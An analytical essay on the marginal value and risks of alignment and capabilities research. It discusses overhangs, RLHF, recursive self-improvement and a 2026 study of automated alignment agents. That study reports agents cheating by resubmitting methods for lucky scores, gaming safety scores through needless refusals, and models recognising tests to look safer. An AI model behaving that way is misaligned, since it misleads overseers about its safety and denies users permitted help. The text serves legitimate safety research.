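In the cases so far, extra alignment research at worst had no direct effect, but it could also do harm if it makes companies willing to release AI that is still dangerous. For example, a cleaning robot that occasionally injures a baby won't sell. If researchers fix the failures that people can see, the robot becomes profitable, and its developer can afford to build a more powerful one.

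Partial progress in alignment research can remove the warning signs that a system is unsafe. This isn't too worrying if failures come in degrees, because the same research also makes each failure less harmful. It is much worse if safety is all or nothing, alignment is very hard and developers don't realise it, because the warning signs then disappear without the final system becoming any safer. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes this danger.

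Harm is possible even if research really does reduce the risk. Companies bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe, so they may accept a much higher risk than the rest of humanity would. Suppose a company knows the risk of releasing its AI and does so if the risk is below some limit, and that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%. This gives:

| Risk if the company releases the AI | Chance that it does | Overall risk |
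| --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 14% | 30% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 6% | 70% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

Safety research that lowers the risk of releasing an advanced AI from 18% to 14% more than doubles the overall risk, because it makes release three times as likely. Once the risk of releasing it is below 10%, each further paper makes everyone safer. A field that stops halfway could therefore leave the world worse off than if it had never started.

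The table assumes that if this company holds its AI back, nobody else releases something similar. If a more reckless competitor would release a similar AI anyway, lowering the risk is simply good. The harm is greatest for research that changes a company's decision, and smallest for research that companies would have done without outside help. Altruistic funders may add more by supporting theoretical work, since companies have little reason to pay for ideas that anyone can use. But if such an idea is what finally makes a dangerous system profitable, the funder also bears more of the responsibility for that system.

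### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue more generally that safety measures can do harm. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. A kind observer should refuse, because the chalk would let her climb higher without preventing her eventual fall, and she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

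Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will happen at some point. They count an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things are expected to be.
3. **Comparison.** With safety measures, AI is expected to be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
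4. **Common decency.** People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't introduce the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to every kind of safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion as a puzzle rather than an obvious truth, and consider three replies. *Optimists* reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Using AI to improve safety wouldn't fully solve these problems. If safety and danger grow at the same pace, danger will sometimes be ahead by chance, and the later this happens,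 the worse it will be.

*Mitigators* accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, like someone putting a net under a climber. The paper replies that these measures face the same obstacles, and that some damage, such as death, is irreversible. Mitigation could also delay failures or make their timing more variable, which is bad if late failures are much worse than early ones. But the paper concedes that some measures both help prevent failure and limit its damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, and she could also grab them to slow a fall, so they might be worth installing.

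*Holists* say that the first failure isn't all that matters. One version of this view is that people learn from a serious failure. The paper finds this unconvincing because the argument against chalk applies again to each new climb. Another version is that the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe, which the paper finds too speculative. It takes more seriously a third version, that if disaster is coming anyway, safety measures could still prevent smaller disasters before it. In its example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but it still saves 2,000 lives. The paper answers that nobody can be sure disaster is coming, and that AI that seems safe might attract more funding and bring disaster sooner.

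The paper classifies holism as a challenge to the comparison premise. However, holists can agree that safety makes the first failure worse. The village example instead undermines the second premise, because a worse first failure no longer means a worse world.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that failure is certain, but its conclusion can still hold without it. Suppose AI without safety measures would soon fail and kill 10,000 people, while AI with them would either never fail or kill all eight billion. If no further failures followed the first, the measures would need to succeed more than 99.9998% of the time to be worth having.

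But an early failure saves the eight billion only if it stops people from building more powerful AI, because otherwise the larger disaster is still ahead. So safety measures are the better option if they are more likely to prevent that disaster than an early failure is to make people give up dangerous AI for good. The paper calls it somewhat naive to expect even a severe failure to end the development of more powerful AI forever. If that's right, a mild failure is even less likely to do so, and safety measures can be far from perfect and still be the better option. The argument is strongest against measures that mainly make AI usable for longer, and weakest against research that could make a permanent difference or show people that they should stop.

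### AI systems as alignment researchers

Soares's serial strands take 25 years because people think slowly. An AI that thinks 40 times as fast could finish one in seven and a half months, if thinking is all it takes. In Greenblatt's example, AI able to take over safety work arrives in late 2030. On that schedule, people could not finish a 25-year strand before AI arrives, so only AI labour could do it unless people delay AI for decades.

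Like Leike, Carlsmith recommends first building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher, which he calls an *alignment MVP* ("minimum viable product"). He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for humans to align a superintelligence without AI help, but now thinks this was the wrong measure. If humans could do that, they could also build an alignment MVP and get its help. They might be able to build one even if they couldn't align a superintelligence on their own.

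This changes which small contributions are valuable. Doing parallel work now isn't worth much if it can be left until a hundred thousand AIs could do it in an afternoon. Work that makes the first AI researchers trustworthy is more urgent, because people need it before they can rely on the AIs for anything else.

Faster thinking doesn't end the race between safety and capabilities, though, because AI will also speed up capabilities research. Carlsmith thinks that if AI does the capabilities work while safety still depends on slow and scarce humans, disaster is likely unless people restrain development or need very little safety work. If AI speeds up both equally, the outcome in the toy model doesn't change, but any step that has to wait for something other than thought, such as a long experiment or a person's approval, becomes the new serial constraint.

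Checking the results could be the hardest of these steps. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, which people can test like other science. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people often have little to go on except thinking about whether it seems right. Soares expects this same kind of research to be serial, so the work that most needs AI's speed may also be the hardest for people to check.

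A comment under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* objects that developers can train an AI to solve problems if they can recognise a solution, but otherwise risk training it to find the flaws in their judgement. Wentworth similarly worries about research that looks fine on a quick reading but isn't. Carlsmith responds by proposing to automate the empirical work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. Another option is to assess the AI's judgement in areas where people can check it, and then trust it elsewhere if it does well, as a manager might with an expert employee.

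Even reliable AI researchers might not be enough. In a comment on Rogero's first essay, Simon Lermen compared alignment to an excavation. The ground could be all sand, and more shovels would eventually finish the job, or there may be bedrock underneath that only a breakthrough of genius can get through. He thinks bedrock is more likely, and that no amount of human-level AI labour would help with it. If he is right, AI would remove the limit on how much work can be done in parallel, but would help much less with work that has to be done in sequence.

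People who plan to rely on AIs to do alignment research still want more time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that a rushed handover to AI is probably the best strategy for developers who can't delay, but that it poses huge risks and more time would be far better. If the AIs work at 40 times human speed, an extra month at that point would allow more than three years of serial research. A small contribution that helps developers wait a month could then be worth more than a much larger one that saves the AIs a few days of parallel work.

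## Whether a small increase in capabilities research does harm

The harm done by a small advance in capabilities depends on how much sooner it makes dangerous AI arrive and how much safety would have improved in the lost time. Research that loses the world a month just before dangerous AI arrives could do serious harm, even if it were a tiny part of all the work on AI.

### Do small advances compound?

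Conjecture argued against Christiano in 2023 that a small advance now becomes a large one later. Progress in a research direction often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until people exhaust the direction. Conjecture illustrated this with a graph of two rising curves. One got a small push early on and reached the level of the first lethal AGI much sooner than the other.

Rohin Shah, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, replied that the push in the graph wasn't small, because it equalled a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe. If AGI arrives in 10 years instead of 15, for example, the push equals five years of work by the entire field. Shah thought a single discovery could speed up progress that much only if it was something like a way to train a model as good as GPT-3 with the computing power used for GPT-2.

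He also rejected the idea behind the graph. If capabilities grow exponentially, an advance puts the world where it would have been a little later, so every later milestone arrives that much earlier. To estimate the harm, you only need to know how long everyone else would have taken to make the same advance.

Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to show that effects compound, and gave an example with money. A discovery worth $2 billion of extra investment, growing at 20% a year, would be worth $12.4 billion after ten years. That is true, but all the other investment grows too. If the total was $100 billion at the start, the discovery puts it 2% ahead, both then and ten years later. The field takes 40 days to grow by 2% at this rate, so the lead stays at 40 days even as its dollar value grows.

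### A jump of one percent

Suppose someone finds an improvement that makes AI 1% more capable overnight, on a scale where capabilities double every four months. The time saved is:

4 months × log₂(1.01) = 0.057 months, or about 1.7 days

*Hyperbolic* growth is faster than exponential growth, because the growth rate itself rises as capabilities improve. In the simplest version, capabilities are inversely proportional to the time left before they become infinite (on paper, at least). A 1% jump then divides the time left by 1.01. With ten years left:

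10 years − (10 years / 1.01) = 0.099 years, or about 36 days

A small advance does twenty times as much harm if growth is hyperbolic, mostly because of how fast capabilities are growing now rather than because of compounding. With ten years left, the hyperbolic curve is rising at only 10% a year, so a 1% jump is more than a month of progress. On an exponential curve rising at 10% a year, the same jump would also save about 36 days. A hyperbolic curve that was currently rising as fast as the first exponential curve would have less than six months left, and the jump would save 1.7 days.

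So Shah's rule holds for both curves, and whenever the speed of progress depends only on how far AI has already come. It fails if an advance also changes how much effort people put in. If the advance attracts enough money and researchers to make all later progress 1% faster, an AGI that was ten years away arrives 36 days sooner on either curve. In this case, Conjecture is right that the initial effect understates the harm.

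### AI systems that do AI research

The rule can also overstate the harm, if progress depends on a supply of researchers and chips that grows anyway. This makes it important to know how much of AI progress comes from AI itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. Let E be the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. With a fixed number of people and chips, there are three cases:

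- If E is below 1, the growth rate falls over time.
- If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If E is above 1, growth accelerates by itself. In the hyperbolic example, E is 2.

Cunningham and colleagues call the third case *self-sustaining acceleration*. They estimate that it requires research productivity to rise by about 15% for each point AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is a compound gain of about 9% per point.

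This estimate gives the loop slightly more than half the strength it needs. The true figure could be lower, since the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate and people's work is only one input to research. It could also be higher, because an average since early 2025 hides any recent increase, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimate also leaves out the loop in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips.

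The result is sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate that it grows tenfold. If the higher estimate is right and their other figures stay the same, the loop is about 1.2 times as strong as a self-sustaining acceleration requires. The evidence therefore favours ordinary exponential growth for now, sustained by continually adding people and chips, but it doesn't rule out such an acceleration soon.

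This matters for small advances because a lead fades when E is below 1. Suppose that outside inputs grow fast enough to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. A 1% improvement is then worth 3.3 days at first, and after t years it is worth:

3.3 days × 3^(−(1 − E)t)

| Strength of the feedback (E) | Lead at first | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.3 days | 1.1 days | 0.4 days |
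| 0.56 | 3.3 days | 2.0 days | 1.3 days |
| 1 | 3.3 days | 3.3 days | 3.3 days |

The middle row uses the 9% figure and assumes that one improvement doesn't make the next easier or harder to find. The lead shrinks because a larger field with more chips would have made the same improvement in less time. So a small advance that doesn't attract extra investment probably hastens dangerous AI less than Shah's rule implies, and much less than Conjecture's graph suggests.

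### What the lost time is worth

Under Soares's 2022 note on serial research, a commenter asked him to put numbers on the harm and offered one of their own. They were interested in the final stretch between the time when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to AGI and the time when AI becomes strongly superintelligent. Each doubling of this stretch, they felt, could be worth about 0.5% to 1% of the future. If we read "1% of the future" as one percentage point on the chance of a safe outcome, an extra month is worth:

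| Length of the final stretch | Value of one extra month |
| --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.11 to 0.22 points |
| 2 years | 0.03 to 0.06 points |
| 5 years | 0.01 to 0.02 points |

If the stretch lasts two years and eight billion people are alive, a month would save an expected 2.4 to 4.7 million lives. This is one person's intuition, and others in the discussion didn't share it. One expected people to build superintelligence before understanding what it would consist of, for example by running an evolutionary search until something worked. In that case the stretch would have a negative length, and making it more negative would be bad.

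The commenter thought some capabilities research might not be harmful, because it could lengthen the final stretch by keeping the systems people actually build close to what is technically possible. Another participant asked why such research wouldn't bring the end of the stretch forward as much as the beginning. On an exponential curve it would, so the final stretch would stay the same length and the world would have less time before it.

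How much safety research is lost when dangerous AI arrives sooner depends on what makes the safety field grow. Suppose the field does 1 unit of research a day now and 10 units a day in the last year before dangerous AI, and that a capabilities advance brings all later AI progress forward by 36 days. If the field grows on a fixed schedule, perhaps because researchers take years to train, it loses 36 days from that last year, or 360 units. If it grows in response to more capable AI, its busiest period also comes earlier, and it loses only 36 days at today's rate, or 36 units.

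Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF relies on the second possibility. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen once systems are much closer to being dangerous. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He doesn't think getting a wake-up call like ChatGPT a week early did major harm, because the world was doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk.

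In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. His critic thought the delay would have been more like 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and the release might start a race between Microsoft and Google. If the release shortened a two-year final stretch by 16 weeks, the commenter's figures would imply a loss of 0.12 to 0.24 percentage points. That is a large loss for one product, but few people would call ChatGPT a small addition.

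### Overhangs

An *overhang* is capability that people could already get from existing systems, hardware or budgets but haven't yet. Christiano argues that holding back RLHF would have created one, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then moved faster once they realised their mistake. For the same reason, he would rather the first AI that transforms society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A company that has just spent $1 billion can probably find $10 billion for the next system, but the same tenfold increase from $10 billion would take $100 billion, which is harder to raise.

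A small calculation shows what this argument requires. Suppose an advance brings the next generation of AI forward by *a* days and dangerous AI forward by *b* days. Safety researchers lose *a* days of work with the old systems and gain *a* − *b* days with the new ones. The trade is worthwhile if:

(value of a day with the new systems) / (value of a day with the old ones) > a / (a − b)

If the new systems arrive 30 days sooner and dangerous AI arrives 6 days sooner, alignment researchers lose 30 days with the old systems and gain 24 with the new ones. To make up for the loss, each day with the new systems has to be worth at least 1.25 days with the old ones. If dangerous AI arrives 24 days sooner, researchers gain only 6 days with the new systems, so each has to be worth at least five days with the old ones. If dangerous AI arrives 30 days sooner, they gain no days with the new systems, and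 the loss can't be made up however much better those systems are.

Christiano thinks overhangs cancel most of the benefit of slowing down, which makes *b* less than half of *a*. It is then enough for a day with the new systems to be worth twice as much as a day without them. Since he thinks such days are far more productive, he can reasonably conclude that the advance helps. But on Shah's exponential curve, *b* equals *a*, so the curve can be used to answer Conjecture's point about compounding but doesn't support the overhang argument. That argument requires the lead to shrink over time. In the middle row of the table, it shrinks from 3.3 days to 1.3 over two years, and a day with the new systems would have to be worth about 1.6 times as much as a day without them.

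Conjecture objected that closing an overhang is no different from discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique. Once it became public, AI companies began training their models to use it. Conjecture claimed that this delay had drastically slowed progress, and Shah asked why anyone should believe that.

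Conjecture's example became stronger when developers built reasoning models, which train on long chains of thought. The technique opened a new direction for research, though it had looked like a way to get more out of existing systems, so bringing it forward also brought forward the work that built on it. This makes *b* larger than someone who expected the lead to fade would have guessed.

Another commenter described two extreme cases. In the first, an overhang is the only remaining obstacle to AGI, so closing it is obviously bad. In the second, AGI is exactly ten years away, and pressing a button would complete five years of capabilities research at once, followed by five years with none. AGI would arrive on the same date, but safety researchers would have five extra years with better systems. To be sure that closing an overhang resembles pressing the button, you would need to know that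 someone would close it anyway and that closing it early would bring no new money or ideas. The commenter thought that people who couldn't be sure shouldn't close it.

Limited compute can also create an overhang. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training compute limits the gains from better algorithms. Beyond that limit, a new algorithm has no effect until there are enough chips to use it. Publishing it early does no immediate harm, but a sudden increase in chips would then produce a larger jump in capabilities.

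### Capability side effects of safety work

It is hard to say how much RLHF improved capabilities. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002, on examples of good answers, and used RLHF for the next, text-davinci-003. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest, while a user who had tested the older model on dialogue found ChatGPT much better as soon as it came out. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF.

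ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, so the product clearly mattered commercially. We can't tell from this figure how much of that success was due to RLHF and how much to a free, convenient chat window.

One critic argued that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have. The reply was that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. The timing matters for any harm RLHF does as well as for any benefit.

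Safety researchers can avoid most capability side effects by following the advice in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* to keep safety gains separate from general capabilities. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who wrote the paper, warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and they include a worksheet for researchers to analyse their own papers. Christiano thinks avoiding everything useful also has a downside, because a safety community that refused to work on commercially valuable problems might do no engineering at all and then struggle to put its ideas into practice. He compares slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more.

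Some safety researchers go further and want to improve particular capabilities on purpose. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) worries about AI that produces convincing but wrong work. A company could ask such an AI to solve alignment, believe its answer and build something far more powerful. Demski therefore suggests that safety researchers help make AI more coherent, for example by making it better at recognising the limits of its own knowledge.

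A commenter replied that if this brings both useful and dangerous capabilities forward by a day, it is simply bad. In the overhang calculation, this is the case where *b* equals *a*. The commenter argued that safety researchers could also get better AI tools by doing nothing for six months, but that obviously wouldn't help. The commenter agreed that some improvements help safety research without removing a main obstacle to dangerous AI, and that people should make those. Demski granted that if the leading companies don't care whether their own AI considers it safe to proceed, sharing almost any insight about capabilities with them is a bad idea.

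Improvements that help only safety may be hard to find, because alignment research and ordinary AI research both need AI that can reason well where nobody can check the answer. A critic of projects to improve this kind of reasoning noticed that their supporters sometimes say that AI companies are neglecting it and that a small team could make real progress. When asked about side effects, they say that companies have already spent billions and found all the easy improvements. Both claims can be true only if the skill that matters for safety is separate from the skills companies want, and the critic doubted that it is.

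Conjecture wanted a much higher standard of proof for all such work, partly because any group can go ahead without the others' agreement. If ten groups independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly judging it useful, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. Conjecture also thought that money and prestige bias people towards capabilities. Shah said he had mostly experienced other incentives, such as social pressure to work on safety, but that doesn't affect the argument about groups acting alone.

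### When the harm is close to nothing

A rough estimate from 2023 put the number of machine learning researchers at 100,000. If each contributes equally, one person's work for a year brings AI forward by about five minutes. If those minutes come out of a two-year final stretch, the commenter's estimate implies that the chance of a safe outcome falls by 4 to 7 in 100 million, an expected loss of 300 to 600 lives. Few people would accept a job that caused that many deaths a year.

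The true harm could easily be a hundred times smaller. Much machine learning research has little to do with AGI, the lead may fade, and the lost minutes may come from today's quieter period instead. The harmlessness argument is sound in some cases. The harm is almost nothing if another team would have published the same result a week later. It is also tiny if the work improves something that isn't holding AI back. For example, if a training method spends 90% of its compute on one process and 10% on another, doubling the efficiency of the second saves only 5%, and eliminating its compute entirely would save only 10%. Finally, if the outcome is already nearly certain, AGI arriving slightly earlier doesn't change it.

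The argument that a small capabilities advance does little harm because the lead it creates soon fades fails in two cases. One is an advance that brings in new money or competitors, which speeds up everyone's later work. The other is an advance that removes the last obstacle to dangerous AI. The argument is also much weaker for work done shortly before advanced AI arrives, when a month of delay is most valuable. If progress has become self-sustaining by then, a lead will no longer fade before it matters.

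Shah pointed out that even where the argument works, it shows only that the harm is small. That can justify accepting the harm as a side effect of research that does enough good to outweigh it, but it is no reason to do research whose only product is more capable AI. A company with a thousand capabilities researchers also can't apply the argument to each of them separately, because if each brings AI forward by five minutes a year, together they bring it forward by about three and a half days a year.

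## What has been measured about the returns to alignment work

Nobody has measured how much an extra year of alignment research changes the chance of a safe outcome, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. But researchers can measure how much a given amount of work reduces a known kind of misbehaviour in an existing model.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The most detailed measurement of this kind is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked as alignment researchers on ten failures, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing).

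For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours trying to make a small open model behave better. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and posted the results on a shared forum. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model.

The measure of success was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

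gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each, which penalizes uneven progress. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 54% but the geometric mean is 19%.

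Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. They also tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. A judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

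For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark, but the size of the improvement varied widely. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the paper lists 82% for their best method. For sycophancy, they closed only 26%.

Methods that scored well on the benchmarks also didn't always do equally well in audits. The winning deception method lowered the Petri audit score from 7.5 to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect 1. The winning prompt injection method lowered it from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way.

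Some of the improvement may have come from sacrificing usefulness. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. None of these drops failed the check, but it used so few test questions that it can only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### Whether more effort bought more

On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. They tested about 150 methods in a typical run. With logarithmic returns, they would have reached 72% in the first quarter, so returns diminished slightly faster than logarithmically. The slow rise afterwards is partly luck, because the best score so far can go up by chance but can never go down.

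In two longer runs, twelve agents, each with eight GPUs, spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in much larger models. A score of 20 in these runs could mean that the agents closed about a fifth of the gap on each of the ten.

| Time | Best score, 32-billion-parameter model | Best score, 72-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
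| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the smaller model, each doubling of the time added about 1.6 points on average, but the gains were very uneven. On the larger model, the agents improved quickly, then submitted 112 more models over 80 hours without improving further. Two runs aren't enough to tell which pattern is normal.

Agents could get much higher safety scores by making the model refuse harmless requests. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model got 48, more than twice the winner's score, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it exceeded their limit on needless refusals. Of the 73 versions they rejected in that run, 69 exceeded this limit. Someone who looked only at the safety scores would have seen far better returns to the same effort.

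Chen and colleagues also checked whether climbing the leaderboard made models safer in Petri, using four methods for each of two failures:

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Untrained | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the median | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from getting from the bottom to the median, rather than from the median to the top. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or such small models may not be able to become much safer in 30 minutes of training. The returns could also be logarithmic, which would look flat on a linear scale. Chen and colleagues say they haven't run the experiments that would separate these explanations. Near the bottom, the deception method left the model worse than no training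 would have, even though the model's benchmark score had gone up slightly.

Using more training data wasn't reliably associated with better results either. For seven of the ten failures, the better methods used about as many examples as the worse ones. The clearest exception was power seeking, where the lowest-scoring tenth of methods used an average of 286 examples and the highest-scoring tenth used 530. These are only correlations, so adding data to a particular method might still improve it.

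In one test on sycophancy, the kind of work mattered more than the amount. Agents that could only use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they tried more methods than the agents in any other run. Allowing one more technique, which trains the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, raised the figure to 18.7%, and removing all the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. This resembles Lermen's bedrock on a very small scale, since more attempts with the permitted tools did not make up for the missing technique. But each set of rules was tested in only one run.

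Gains from work on a single benchmark mostly did not carry over to others. One team closed 71% of the gap on the prompt injection benchmark it was working on. On two others, its method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three larger teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark and trained 453 methods between them. The winning methods did much better on the benchmark used to select them but, on average, no better on the rest.

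### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods. All had worked in the field for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

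The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. For deception, the best human idea closed 20% of the gap. For three of the failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the capability check.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, not counting the GPUs, while a single idea from a researcher could cost $1,200.

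Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans never saw any results. A method scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark, and an agent that got a zero could look for the problem and try again, but a human researcher could not.

Selection also inflates the agents' scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring method would look about 13 points better than it was. The people who took part may not have been the strongest in the field, since researchers at leading AI companies have more time and resources.

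Comparing the two best ideas for reducing deception suggests that repeated testing explains much of the difference. Both train the model to give its own honest answer when someone pressures it. They differ mostly in the details, which an agent can improve by trial and error.

In another experiment, agents started from a human idea in 30 automated runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents could read the published literature, and those given a human idea could abandon it after a fair try.

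The experiment suggests that trying out fixes for a well-defined failure has become very cheap. The $4 an hour leaves out the human work this requires. People had to choose the benchmarks and read sample questions and answers to check that each benchmark measured the right thing. Somebody also has to check the agents, which cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted a method they had already tried, to get a higher score by chance.

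Earlier work in 2026 had similar results. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an automated agent had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether AI could help supervise models smarter than people. In the underlying research, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents looked for ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and they outperformed human researchers. That problem is closer to the one people will face with superhuman AI, but agents can still run an experiment and see whether their results have improved.

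### Progress from one model to the next

Leike reported that Anthropic's audit scores improved during 2025, but a trend like this doesn't show how much additional alignment research contributed. New models also differ in their training data and capabilities, and nobody trains a second copy of each one without the extra safety work for comparison.

Chen and colleagues came closer to such a comparison with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training on data relevant to alignment but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gives a model before release. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, to fix all ten failures at once. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had around 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on a score based on Petri, compared with 72% for the released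 model. Published recipes for training other models use about 300,000 to 1.4 million human or automated comparisons between answers.

The comparison favors the small effort, which appears to bring a huge return while everything else Anthropic does appears to add very little. This is because Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same score that decided the winner, while full alignment training also has to deal with problems outside the ten failures.

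A more serious difficulty is that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Suppose a model never recognises tests and misbehaves 10% of the time. If the next model recognises 80% of tests, never misbehaves in those, and is otherwise the same, measured misbehaviour falls to 2%, while misbehaviour in ordinary use stays at 10%. In a 2025 post, Redwood Research argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5's gaming of evaluations "seriously undermines" alignment tests.

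In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models more aware of being tested. The two open models they started with almost never showed signs of recognising the audits. Such awareness is harder to rule out in the most capable models, whose trend matters most. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might go through afterwards.

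### Expert guesses at different levels of effort

Since experiments can't yet reach the final outcome, the only figures that connect it to effort are people's judgements. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, set out five scenarios with steadily less political will behind them:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI develops slowly.
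- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years for safety work.
- **Plan C:** the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on misalignment, and hands the work over to AI quickly.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute and little support.
- **Plan E:** hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. By these estimates, moving from Plan E to Plan A raises the odds of avoiding a takeover from 1:3 to about 13:1, a gain of 5.3 bits in log odds.

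This fits his claim that risk responds strongly to effort, but alignment research shouldn't get credit for all 68 points. Plan A also includes a decade of delay and an international agreement, and research might achieve much less without them. The estimates are more directly useful for judging work that makes a better plan more likely. If a campaign made Plan A 0.1 percentage points more likely and Plan E 0.1 points less likely, it would lower the overall risk by 0.068 points.

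A participant in one discussion of these plans argued that the important thing is the whole curve relating years of extra time to the chance of success, and was trying to survey experts about it. In the participant's experience, supporters of Plan A tend to think a reasonable attempt at a controlled transition would probably go well, while sceptics expect it to go badly by default because they think people keep missing the hard parts of the problem. The two groups would draw very different curves, and Greenblatt's figures are one person's guess at two points on the curve.

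### A calculation for one career

In 2022, someone considering a career in AI safety tried to estimate how much one researcher contributes to averting disaster. They put the field's chance of averting disaster at 10% in futures where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could plausibly matter, then divided that by the expected number of people in the field. With 1,000 people, each would account for 0.01 percentage points.

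One commenter objected that this gives the average value of a researcher, not the marginal value. A field of 500 people would probably be much more than half as likely to succeed as a field of 1,000, so the next person to join adds less than the average.

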